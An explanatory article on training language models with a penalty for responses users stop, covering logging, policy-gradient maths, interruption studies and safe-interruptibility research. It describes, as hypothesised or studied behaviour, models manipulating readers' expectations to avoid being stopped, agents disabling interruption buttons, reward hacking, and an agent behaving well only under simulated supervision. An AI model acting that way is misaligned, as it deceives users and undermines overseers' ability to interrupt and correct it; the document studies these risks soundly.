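# Penalizing stopped AI responses and the incentive to avoid being cut off

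## How a stopped response becomes a training example

Chat products built on large language models show an answer while the model is still writing it, and most let the user stop it with a button. Companies that train these models look for signs of what users like, and a stop is an obvious candidate because it is easy to collect and seems to show displeasure. A stop penalty is a training rule that gives a response a lower score because the user stopped it. Training under this rule favours whatever keeps readers from pressing the button. Better writing can do that, but so might a soothing first sentence, a mistake placed late in the response, or a line asking the reader to wait for the end. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the rule, so the case for concern rests partly on the mathematics of training and partly on systems that learned from similar signals.

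### From the screen to the log

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. At each step, the model takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and draws one. It adds that token to the text and repeats the step until it draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

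Chat products stream responses, sending the text to the screen in small pieces as the model generates it. Anthropic's *Streaming messages*, a guide for developers, lists the events in order: an opening event, a series of text pieces (in one example, "Hello" and "!" arrive separately), a notice of why the text ended, and a closing event. The notice reads "end_turn" when the model finishes its answer. Many models also produce reasoning before the answer, which a product may summarize or hide. A user can therefore press stop before the first word of the answer appears.

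Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to undo the last commit in Git, a program that keeps the history of a software project. The model begins "Git stores every commit as a snapshot of the project" and continues explaining. After four seconds and 60 tokens, the user presses stop and types "just the command please". A typical log would contain the prompt, the 60 tokens (the stopped response), the time of the stop, and the user's next message. It would not include the rest of the answer, which the model never wrote, or show how far the user had read.

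Existing software can keep records like this. *Stopping Streams*, part of the documentation for AI SDK, a toolkit for building chat interfaces, describes one routine that runs when a stream completes and another that runs when someone aborts it. The second can save the partial text. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, also separates the two cases, though its labels are easy to confuse. According to *Interrupt Hooks in Codex CLI v0.150.0* (2026), the "Interrupt" event fires when the user cancels, and the "Stop" event fires when the model finishes normally. *Class RealtimeResponseStatus* lists more specific reasons a response in OpenAI's live conversation interface may end early: the user's program cancelled it, the user began to speak, it reached a length limit, or a safety filter cut it off. *Message Types in Claude Code Transcripts* documents the transcripts from Anthropic's coding agent,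 which include timestamps and separate entries for user interrupts.

Such records can go wrong in two ways. First, a dropped connection or a closed page also ends a stream, so AI SDK's *abort breaks resumable streams* advises developers to give deliberate stops a separate signal. Without one, the log mixes connection failures with signs of user displeasure. Second, the button may halt only the display. According to the AI SDK documentation, the server may keep generating unless the developer has enabled cancellation. The saved answer could then contain text that the user never saw, and a program that checked only the saved text could classify it as a response that finished without being stopped.

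The user's next message is often the most informative part of the record. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation, and 40% made a new request. Another 26.5% retried the same request with feedback or clarification, such as "just the command please", while 4.8% repeated the prompt unchanged and 1.25% expressed satisfaction. These shares cover all conversations, not only those with a stopped response, so they show only what kinds of evidence a next message can carry.

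### From the log to the weights

The simplest form of the stop penalty scores a completed response +1 and a stopped response −1, regardless of accuracy, length or the user's next message. It excludes responses that ended for other reasons, such as a lost connection or a length limit. The rationale is that a user may stop a response because it isn't what they want, which is the example the AI SDK documentation gives of why someone would stop a stream.

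Developers use reinforcement learning to turn scores into changes in a model. The model is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability, and the score is called the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a procedure in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer rates them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current version of the model. This matters because the update estimates how the average reward would change if the current policy changed a little, and responses from an older version give that estimate for the older version. Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases a new version of one model to users as often as every five hours to keep training close to on-policy, according to Jackson,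 Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

The methods that popularized reinforcement learning for language models belong to the policy gradient family. For a response with a single score, the rule that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out comes to this:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

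Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. R is the score of the response, and b is a baseline, in the simplest case the average score over a batch of responses. The token at position t is a_t, and s_t is everything before it, including the prompt. The last factor, the gradient of the token's log-probability, is the direction in which to move the weights to make a_t more likely after s_t. The weights move in that direction if the score is above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it is below. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected value.

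If the Git answer is in a batch of 1,000 responses and users stopped 100 of them, the average score is (900 − 100) / 1,000, or 0.8. Each completed response therefore enters the update with a weight of +0.2 and each stopped one with a weight of −1.8, which is nine times as large in size.

All 60 tokens get the same −1.8, at least under methods without a value network, a second model that estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. That includes the word that irritated the user, the accurate statements around it, and any words on the screen that the user had not yet reached. In a simplified example, the model can begin only with "Git", with probability 0.30, or "Use", with probability 0.70. If the first token was "Git" and the update acted directly on the raw scores from which the model computes these probabilities, a step size of 0.1 would lower the probability of "Git" to about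 0.25. Real training takes far smaller steps, and it changes weights that the model uses for all its answers, so some of the effect spreads to other prompts.

In this case the update looks right, because the user wanted a command and the model is now a little less likely to open with a long explanation. But the update would have been the same if the user had pressed stop because the phone rang.

Live data add another source of noise. Some methods set the baseline by comparing several answers to the same prompt, but a chat log usually contains only one answer per prompt, so the developer has to use an average across different prompts or a learned estimate. With a plain average, answers to the kinds of questions where people often stop the response will tend to get low marks whatever their wording. This evens out only over a great deal of data.

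Developers often add a second term, the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, a frozen earlier copy, and the penalty subtracts a multiple of that distance from the reward. Lambert describes it as the most popular safeguard of its kind, used in most training from human feedback as of 2026. The penalty is large when the new model often writes things that the reference model would almost never have written, whether the change is for better or worse. It is small when a phrase that the reference model already used fairly often becomes more common.

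Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the developers of the Chinese model GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up learning, and that the recipes for the Kimi models, from K2 to K3, do not include one. These cases come from training agents to carry out tasks with tools. He connects the penalty's smaller role with rewards that a program can verify, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward model's estimates. A stop does not show whether the answer was correct, so a developer who trained on stops would have more reason than most to keep the penalty.

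### Two milder versions

A developer who found −1 too harsh might give a stopped response 0 instead. In the same batch the average score becomes 0.9, so completed responses enter the update at +0.1 and stopped ones at −0.9, exactly half the earlier values. Because 0 is still the lowest score, the update pushes the model in the same direction at half the strength. The change matters only when something else competes with the stop penalty, such as the KL penalty or a separate score for helpfulness.

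In the other version, the developer trains a reward model on the logs to predict the stop probability, which is the chance that the reader halts the response at a given point, given the text shown so far. Responses with a higher predicted stop probability get lower scores. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar predictor, built at Meta for heart-emoji reactions, and the same design would work with stops as the label. A predictor can score answers that no user has seen, including several answers to the same prompt, which solves the baseline problem. It also averages over many users, so a single stop caused by a ringing phone has little effect. But averaging doesn't remove systematic patterns. If readers stop less often after a reassuring opening, an accurate predictor will reward reassuring openings. The policy can also learn to exploit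 the predictor's mistakes, a problem the plain rule avoids because it has no predictor.

### What developers have disclosed

No developer appears to have publicly described scoring stopped responses as failures, whether at −1, at 0 or through a predictor. This is only weak evidence that none does so privately, since companies rarely publish all their reward signals and the logs described above already contain the necessary data. For now, the stop penalty is hypothetical, and the closest documented practice involves a different button.

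Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots for entertainment. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used the app's logs to label responses automatically. One scheme gave 0 to any response that the user had asked the app to regenerate and 1 to every other response. Another gave 0 to the last one or few responses of a conversation, on the theory that they had failed to keep the user talking. The company trained reward models on labels like these, using a dataset of 50 million partial conversations. The app then generated several candidate replies, four in one set of experiments, and showed the user the one that the reward model scored highest. In live tests the approach lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised user retention by more than 30%.

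The regeneration label is similar to the stop penalty because the whole response counts as a failure if the user presses a button and as a success otherwise. The comparison is limited in two ways. First, the chatbot's own weights never changed, so the reward model could only be used to select among replies the chatbot was already producing, whereas a policy trained on the same score could drift towards replies it would almost never have written before. Second, success was measured by engagement, so longer conversations show that the method increased what it selected for, but not whether the replies were any better.

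Larger developers have disclosed training on reactions other than stops. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, which it withdrew within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's account mentions usage patterns only as something it compares when testing a candidate model on a small group of users. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains that Cursor trains its code-completion model on whether users accept a suggestion. An open-source imitation of that system, described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user has not accepted it within ten seconds, even if the user is only hesitating. Han and colleagues' list of candidate signals includes whether the user continues the conversation or returns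 the next day, but not whether the user stops a response. Anthropic does examine what triggers interruptions in its coding agent, as part of research on how much autonomy users allow it.

Academic results on signals of this sort are mixed. An early attempt, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), tried to improve a chatbot by optimizing for signals such as the number, length and sentiment of people's subsequent replies. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the content of users' follow-up messages as well as their tone, which helped on a test of short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. What people do while reading also seems to carry some information. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid participants as they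 read model responses. With these data, a reward model predicted their preferences with 64% accuracy, against 55% from the text alone. People also stop responses while reading, so a stop probably carries some information about quality. But it is a much cruder signal than mouse movements, and even with mouse and gaze data the reward model was wrong about one preference in three.

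## Why people stop a response

The stop penalty makes sense only if people press stop because they dislike what they are reading. Work on voice assistants has often treated interruptions as signs of dissatisfaction. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020), for example, lists cancelling an exchange and talking over the system among them. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of why people stop ordinary chat responses. The closest data come from coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands while the user watches.

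### Interruptions of coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic had its model Claude examine each interruption together with the surrounding session, and then grouped similar reasons. These were the common ones:

| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
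| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to proceed alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing the code | 7% |
| To change the requirements mid-task | 5% |

The shares add up to 68% because the table leaves out other reasons. The last three rows make up 19% of all interruptions, and none of them implies that anything was wrong with what the agent had written. The true share of such interruptions could well be higher, because some of the unlisted reasons may not imply a fault either, and the largest row combines corrections, which point to a mistake, with technical context that the user had left out. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses with 100 stops, 19% would be 19 responses that enter the update at −1.8 each although their text was not at fault. Together they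 would carry as much weight as 171 completed responses.

This assumes the labels are correct. Claude produced them, and privacy constraints kept Anthropic from checking them by reading the underlying sessions. A user who takes over the next step may do so because the agent was about to get it wrong, which would make the stop a complaint.

The study also found that people with around ten sessions behind them interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work in reply to one message), while more experienced users interrupted in about 9%. This difference suggests that stops don't simply measure bad output. Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, so someone who approves actions one at a time has little need to interrupt. Experienced users more often let the agent run without asking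 (in over 40% of sessions by their 750th, against roughly 20% for newer users) and step in when something goes wrong. They may also bring harder tasks. Either way, training with a stop penalty would rely mostly on feedback from people who supervise by interrupting, and a new user who objects at the approval step might never produce a stop.

Some evidence does suggest that people intervene less when the work is better. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, although the staff were also gaining experience during those months.

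### Objections that come after the end

A stop penalty also rewards every response that nobody stopped, so it matters how many of those were bad. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to estimate this, using almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep a project's code. The developers had chosen to install a tool from Entire.io that logs each session and links it to the code they eventually saved. A language model classified the users' messages to identify corrections, rejections of the agent's work, and reports of failures, which the paper calls pushback.

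In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they let it finish and then pushed back. Even if every interruption was an objection, interruptions would account for only about one in eleven of the turns to which users objected.

In training, 955 out of 1,000 such turns would reach their end and score +1. But 457 of those rewards (48%) would go to work that the user then objected to.

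The 45.7% figure is rough. On 100 messages, the model's labels matched the researchers' labels 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback. The "correction" label also covers users who changed their minds, which isn't the agent's fault. But even if only half of the apparent pushback were real, stops would still catch just one objection in six.

The stop penalty would handle the paper's example of an interruption well. A user asked the agent to update a README, the file that introduces a software project, and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and sent the original request again, word for word. Other interruptions are harder to interpret. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to leave its planning mode, a step that accounts for only about 0.1% of its actions overall. Baumann and colleagues infer that users often redirect the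 agent after it finalizes a plan and before it changes any code. Some of those plans were presumably bad, but others may have been clear enough that users realized they wanted something else, and the penalty would apply equally to both.

The two studies cover different populations. Anthropic's figures come from general interactive use of its own product in late 2025 and early 2026. SWE-chat covers early adopters of a new logging tool who work on public code, between January and September 2026, and about 16% of its sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. SWE-chat includes eight widely used agents, but its interruption and pushback rates cover only Claude Code, to allow a comparison with Anthropic's figures. The studies roughly agree on how often people interrupt, but they disagree on how often the agent stops to ask a question. Anthropic reports that the agent does this more often than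 users interrupt, while SWE-chat found it in only about 3% of turns.

SWE-chat also omits sessions in which the user abandons the agent's work entirely, because these never reach the public record. The dataset is therefore likely to miss many cases where a user stops a response and then gives up, which is probably the clearest sign that the response was bad.

The reasons people stop coding agents only partly apply to chat, because stopping an agent can prevent a change to the user's files, while stopping a chat response mostly saves time.

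### Leaving because the answer was enough

Search companies have dealt with a similar problem for much longer, when users leave a search without clicking on anything. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, a 2009 paper by the Google researchers Li, Huffman and Tokuda, disputes the obvious reading that the results were poor. It defines a good abandonment as a search that the user left without clicking or searching again because the results page had already met the need. For example, someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" can read the exchange rate and leave.

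Researchers sampled abandoned searches from Google's logs in three countries and judged how many a results page could in principle have answered. For searches on phones, the share was 54.8% in the United States, 49.8% in China and 32.3% in Japan. For searches on computers, it was 31.8%, 23.3% and 19.0%, respectively. These are upper bounds, since the researchers imagined an ideal results page. The pages Google actually returned had clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of the phone searches judged answerable and 56% of those on computers.

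Li and colleagues could not ask the users what they wanted, and a footnote shows how easily judgments about this can be wrong. One of the three researchers was watching a team called IUPUI play basketball and searched for the name on his phone. Their rules classed this as a search for a website, which a results page cannot satisfy. But he only wanted to know which university it was, and he put his phone away after seeing the answer on the results page.

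*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Microsoft, reached a similar result with better evidence than the earlier work. Trained judges watched video recordings of search sessions and rated 53.2% of 1,895 abandoned searches as successful, in a sample that deliberately included many difficult sessions. The team then built a model to tell successful abandonments from unsuccessful ones using scrolling, time on the page and rewording of the search. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each of the two groups, was 0.68, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.45 for an older rule for the same task.

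AI-generated summaries make the ambiguity worse, because they answer more questions on the results page. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked 900 American adults, who ended their browsing session after 26% of results pages with an AI summary and 16% of those without one. Some presumably had their answer and others had given up, but the browsing records don't show which. Clicks are ambiguous too. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* that a person who opens a search result below a summary and reads it for over 30 seconds may be looking for something the summary left out or following up an interest it sparked.

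The same thing can happen in a chat. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) notes that people may leave such a system once they have the answer they want, without giving positive feedback. Suppose the Git answer had given the command first and then explained commits. A user who copied the command and pressed stop would leave the same partial text in the log as one who stopped the answer out of irritation.

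The search figures do not apply directly to stopped responses, because stopping a response takes a deliberate click and leaving a results page takes no effort. Readers who have what they need can let the model finish, and the log then shows a completed response. They have a reason to press stop mainly when the running text is in their way, such as when they want to ask the next question. Good stops are therefore probably a smaller share of all stops than good abandonments are of abandoned searches. This is consistent with the Claude Code data, in which users had enough help in 7% of interruptions.

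According to *SpokenUS* (2026), users interrupt up to 25% of responses in spoken dialogue systems. Its categories of interruption include users who have heard enough to move on, users who want to correct an error, and users who did not understand. Other interruptions are accidental. *Duplex Conversation* (2022) examined past traffic from a system that treated confidently recognized speech as an attempt to interrupt, and found that only 11% of the detected interruptions were real. The rest came from background noise, the system's own echo, short acknowledgements from the user, and replies the system had begun before the user finished speaking. A stop button avoids most of these mistakes, but they can still occur in a chatbot's voice mode.

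### Sorting stops by cause

For training, it helps to know whether a user stopped a response because of its content, because of its length or speed, or for reasons unrelated to the response.

When people stop a response because it is wrong, confusing or off the task, the stop penalty usefully discourages those faults, but only the ones readers notice in time. The benefit is less clear when the user left out important context, because the response may have been a sensible reading of the request that didn't suit this user. Across many users, the penalty would favour whichever reading the fewest people stop. It would also favour clarifying questions, partly because a one-line question ends before anyone can stop it, whether or not it was worth asking.

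People may stop a response because it is too long or too slow, even if every word is correct. Penalizing a stop over length teaches the model to write less, which suits a user who wanted only a command but may not suit one who needed the explanation. If an overloaded server caused the delay, nothing in the text could have prevented it, yet the penalty still makes that text less likely. If long reasoning before the answer caused the delay, the penalty favours less reasoning, which may make the answers worse.

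People also stop a response when they have read enough, and this case is the most awkward for the penalty. The Git answer could avoid such a stop by ending right after the command, or by holding the command back until the last line to make the reader wait. Both versions would score +1, but only the first is an improvement.

Users sometimes stop a response for reasons of their own, such as a ringing phone, a change of plan or a wish to do the next step by hand. If these stops were equally likely whatever the model wrote, the penalty would lower the average reward of every possible response to the prompt by the same amount, and over enough data the stops would add only noise. But a longer response leaves more time for the phone to ring. A change of plan may also depend on the text. If a clear explanation shows users that they asked for the wrong thing and they stop the response, the penalty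 would count against the explanation for being useful.

A stop alone does not show which of these causes led to it. Users often give the reason in their next message, but the simple stop penalty does not take that message into account.

### How noisy feedback from chat logs is

Liu and colleagues also tested a method that uses only whether feedback was positive or negative, not its content. They trained two small models to favour responses that had drawn positive feedback and avoid those that had drawn negative feedback, which is close to what a stop penalty does. The conversations came from two collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the second of which comes from a website where people compare models. The models were scored on WildBench, a test made up of difficult requests from real users. Vicuna-7B's score fell from 26.0 to 24.3 with the WildChat data and to 21.3 with the LMSYS data.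 Mistral-7B's score rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with the WildChat data and to −18.8 with the LMSYS data.

Part of the trouble was that feedback depended on the request as well as the response. In the LMSYS data, many of the messages of praise came from users who were encouraging a model to break its safety rules. Negative feedback there tended to follow requests that were less specific than average. Vague requests would also affect a stop penalty, since they make a response more likely to miss what the user wanted. Some of the noise, however, came from the language model that sorted the messages into positive, negative and neutral, which agreed with human annotators on only 55% of them in the more demanding of two tests. A log of stops would not contain this error, because stops don't need to be sorted this way.

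Using implicit signals to choose responses can also make them better in one way and worse in another. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, annotators preferred responses chosen with one length-based signal over the baseline by 12 points. But signals of this type, which roughly favour longer conversations, tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages. Signals that combined length with the user's positive sentiment or joy tended to produce fewer such messages.

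Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such feedback is more useful than these results suggest. They had models revise faulty responses both with and without the user's complaint. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller model did so in 53% and 26%. They attribute the earlier, weaker results partly to the use of language models as judges. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, a judge model preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The success rates are approximate because they come from an automatic check that agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations.

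Even if their argument is right, it offers little support for a stop penalty. The gains came from what users wrote, and a stop includes no written feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a model to filter out feedback that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, which left only 47.9% of it. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the feedback is useful only for that person. The filter could remove it because the user had written down the reason. If the same person had pressed stop at the word "bacon" and closed the page, the log would contain half a recipe and no reason, and the penalty would make the model less likely to write that recipe for anyone.

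## How penalizing stops changes what the model writes

Under the simplest stop penalty, the text of a response affects its score only through whether the reader stops it, so changes that make a stop less likely raise the expected score. Only experiments could show how strongly a real model would respond to this incentive.

### The chance of reaching the end

Divide a response into n chunks, such as sentences, and suppose the reader can press stop between any two of them. Let q_t be the stop probability after chunk t, given the prompt and all the text shown so far. A response reaches its end only if the reader lets it continue at every one of the n − 1 gaps, so its chance of completion, S, is

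$$S = \prod_{t=1}^{n-1} (1 - q_t)$$

Under the +1/−1 rule, the expected score is

$$S \cdot (+1) + (1 - S) \cdot (-1) = 2S - 1$$

Suppose the stop probability is 5% at every gap. A ten-chunk response has nine gaps, so S is 0.95⁹, or 0.63, and the expected score is 0.26. A five-chunk response has four gaps, so S is 0.81 and the expected score is 0.63. Halving the response more than doubles the expected score, even though the remaining chunks are no better.

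The model can also keep all ten chunks and lower the stop probability. Clearer and more accurate text would do this by giving readers fewer reasons to stop. So would text that is no better but makes readers reluctant to stop, perhaps by telling them that the important part comes last. Suppose either change cuts the stop probability from 5% to 2%:

| Response | Stop probability at each gap | S | Expected score |
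|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chunks | 5% | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Five chunks | 5% | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Ten chunks, better written | 2% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Ten chunks, no better, but readers are reluctant to stop | 2% | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The last two rows have the same score, and more data would not separate them, because the formula depends on the text only through the number of chunks and the stop probabilities. Which of the two a model learns depends on how often it already writes each kind of text and how much each one lowers the stop probability. Claims that the answer gets better later may well be easier to learn, since a stock sentence takes a few tokens and fits almost any topic, while better accuracy requires many separate improvements. The KL penalty would barely restrain such a sentence if it was already common.

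This rule always favors a shorter response, down to a single chunk, which has no gaps and always scores +1. At a 5% stop probability, adding a second chunk to a one-chunk response lowers the expected score by 0.10, and adding an eleventh to a ten-chunk response lowers it by about 0.06. Only another part of training can make a longer response worthwhile. If the developer also scores helpfulness, for example, the eleventh chunk is worth adding only if it raises that score by more than about 0.06 on average.

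### Stops that ignore the text

The simple stop penalty leaves out dropped connections and length limits, but only if the log identifies them correctly. Suppose it doesn't, and the connection drops with probability c at each gap. If the reader independently stops with probability r_t, the chance of completion splits into two parts:

$$S = (1-c)^{n-1} \times \prod_{t=1}^{n-1} (1-r_t)$$

The first part depends only on the number of chunks. Over enough data, dropped connections can therefore teach the model only to be brief. With c at 2%, a ten-chunk response that no reader ever chose to stop would still average 0.67, against 0.84 for a five-chunk one. A length limit works similarly, except that it never cuts off a response before the limit and always cuts off one that would run past it.

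A constant chance of being cut off has the same form as discounting, a common technique in reinforcement learning that multiplies a reward by a fixed factor, γ, for every step of delay. If a stopped response scored 0 instead of −1 and dropped connections were the only cause of stops, the expected score would be (1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹, which is a reward of 1 discounted over n − 1 steps with γ = 1 − c. Experiments with discounting therefore give some idea of how stops that don't depend on the text would affect what the model writes.

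*IterResearch* (2025) describes training a research agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0.995. It compares two runs that both reach the right answer, one in five steps and the other in twenty. The third step earns 7.8% more reward in the shorter run. With this discount, the average run became 5.7% shorter, although the reward contained no explicit penalty for length.

Heavier discounting can make a model worse at hard tasks. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry out tasks across several applications, rewarding each step for the progress it made. With a γ of 0.95, the agents took fewer steps but failed more of the hard tasks, and training without a discount worked better at all three model sizes. Chat responses differ from agent runs, but the result suggests that a constant stop probability would do the most harm on questions that need long answers.

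Ending early can also raise a model's score when the model hasn't been efficient. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained small language models to reach a goal on a grid and subtracted one point per step. Walking into water also ended the episode. Several models learned to head for the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal and because a quick failure lost fewer points than a long, unsuccessful search.

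When readers stop because of what they have read, the r_t terms vary with the text, and the model can raise its score in all three ways. Only some real stops are caused by the text, so the penalty would push the model both towards shorter responses and towards whatever content keeps readers from stopping.

### Safely interruptible agents

Researchers studied a similar problem in robots and simulated agents before chatbots were common. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Its operators want it to prefer the outside work. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which gives it no reward. The reward for going outside therefore averages 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside. The reward was right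 for the task, but the human interventions changed what the robot learned from it.

Their remedy starts by treating an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, as if the robot itself had decided to shut down. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns to act in the way that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. The formal definition allows the agent to ignore some interruptions early in training so that it can explore, but the chance that an interruption takes effect must rise towards 1. In the long run, the agent's own policy must do as well as the best uninterrupted policy would from the situations the agent has reached.

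Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the immediate reward r and the discounted value of the next situation, s′:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

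Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation, whatever the agent does there. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Q-learning values being outside at 1 however often people shut the robot down. Sarsa averages the two outcomes and arrives at 0.5, which is less than the robot would earn by sorting boxes. (These figures ignore discounting.)

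Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn about one way of acting while the agent follows another. Sarsa is on-policy and learns the value of what the agent actually does, including during interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, provided the agent still tries every action often enough, and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its update, which then uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed. They leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, such as policy gradients, can be fixed as easily.

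*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tested A2C, a policy gradient method, and Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, on a small grid. To reach its goal, the agent had to cross a square where it had a 50% chance of being frozen for the rest of the episode. It could remove this risk by taking a detour to press a button. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow did not press it, but only once it was trained on the action the interruption forced on it rather than the action it had proposed.

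*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether a training method takes interventions into account depends on the objective it pursues and on whether an intervention counts as a changed action or as part of the environment. Knowing that a method is on-policy or off-policy is not enough to tell. Even Q-learning, an off-policy method, takes an intervention into account if it counts as part of the environment.

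One experiment closely parallels a model learning to write text that avoids stops without being better. A supervisor ran each agent in simulation and aborted the real task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. An agent trained with a method that simply maximized total reward learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. An agent trained with Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept catching it.

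The stop penalty does not offer this protection. In the log, a stop appears as the end of the text, not as a different token that the model chose. Even Q-learning would include the resulting −1 in its estimates. A policy gradient uses the score directly. On average, it weights each token by the mean score of the responses that continue from that token, minus the baseline.

Suppose the model can continue the Git answer in two equally accurate ways and chooses each half the time. If 60% of readers reach the end after the first continuation and 80% after the second, their average scores are 0.2 and 0.6. With a baseline of 0.4, the update makes the first less likely, with a weight of −0.2, and the second more likely, with a weight of +0.2, regardless of why more readers stayed for the second.

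Langlois and Everitt found that REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, behaved differently from the other methods when the environment replaced its actions, and they leave a precise account of this to future work. But a stop does not replace any of the model's tokens. The model sampled every token in the log, so with on-policy training the update still points, on average, towards a higher expected score.

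### A causal test for the incentive

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general way to check whether an objective rewards control over some event. It uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One node represents the system's decision, and another represents its utility, the quantity it is supposed to maximize. The system can have an incentive to control an event if a path of arrows leads from the decision through the event to the utility.

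For the stop penalty, the decision is the text, the event is the stop and the utility is the score. The text affects whether the reader stops, and the stop determines the score, so this is a path from the text to the score, and the only one.

A path shows only that an incentive is possible. Under the formal definition, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, the expected score would change if the event took the value it would have had after a different decision, with everything else unchanged. Suppose the best available response has an S of 0.81. If readers stopped it as often as they stop a response with an S of 0.63, its expected score would fall from 0.63 to 0.26, although its text would be the same. The incentive therefore exists whenever the available responses differ in how often readers stop them.

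The same test applies to anything the text affects that in turn affects whether the reader stops the response. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Because posts can change a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks, the system has an incentive to influence those opinions. In chat, the text affects what readers expect from the rest of the answer, and those expectations affect whether they stop it. The stop penalty therefore creates an incentive to influence readers' expectations, whether or not those expectations are correct.

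The test requires knowing the causal structure, which is fairly easy here because the developer writes the scoring rule. It does not measure how strong an incentive is, so it cannot show whether training would favour writing better or just discouraging stops. It also leaves out side effects, which are changes that accompany the best policy but don't help raise the score.

### When the incentive disappears

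The model has an incentive to avoid being stopped only if its text, including the length, affects the chance of a stop and the stop affects its score. Developers have more control over the second condition, since they can choose a score that does not depend on whether the stop happened.

In *Parenting* (2019), a human guided an agent on a grid that contained an interruption square and a button to disable it. The agent lost no reward when an episode ended early. After 50 queries to the human, the agent's preferred route did not include the button in any of 100 trials. The human also never favoured examples of the agent avoiding interruption, so the result could be due to the reward, this guidance or both.

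Another approach is to make an agent indifferent to how long it runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who designed a reward to make agents equally likely to choose each available run length and perform well at the length they chose. Their agents came close to the best possible result on both measures, though again only in gridworlds.

Stopping a response can lower its score even if the grader ignores the stop button. If the grader rates only the text produced before the stop, the response may score badly because it is incomplete. To keep the stop from affecting the score, the grader would have to rate the same complete answer whether or not the reader stopped it, but the log usually doesn't contain the rest of a stopped answer.

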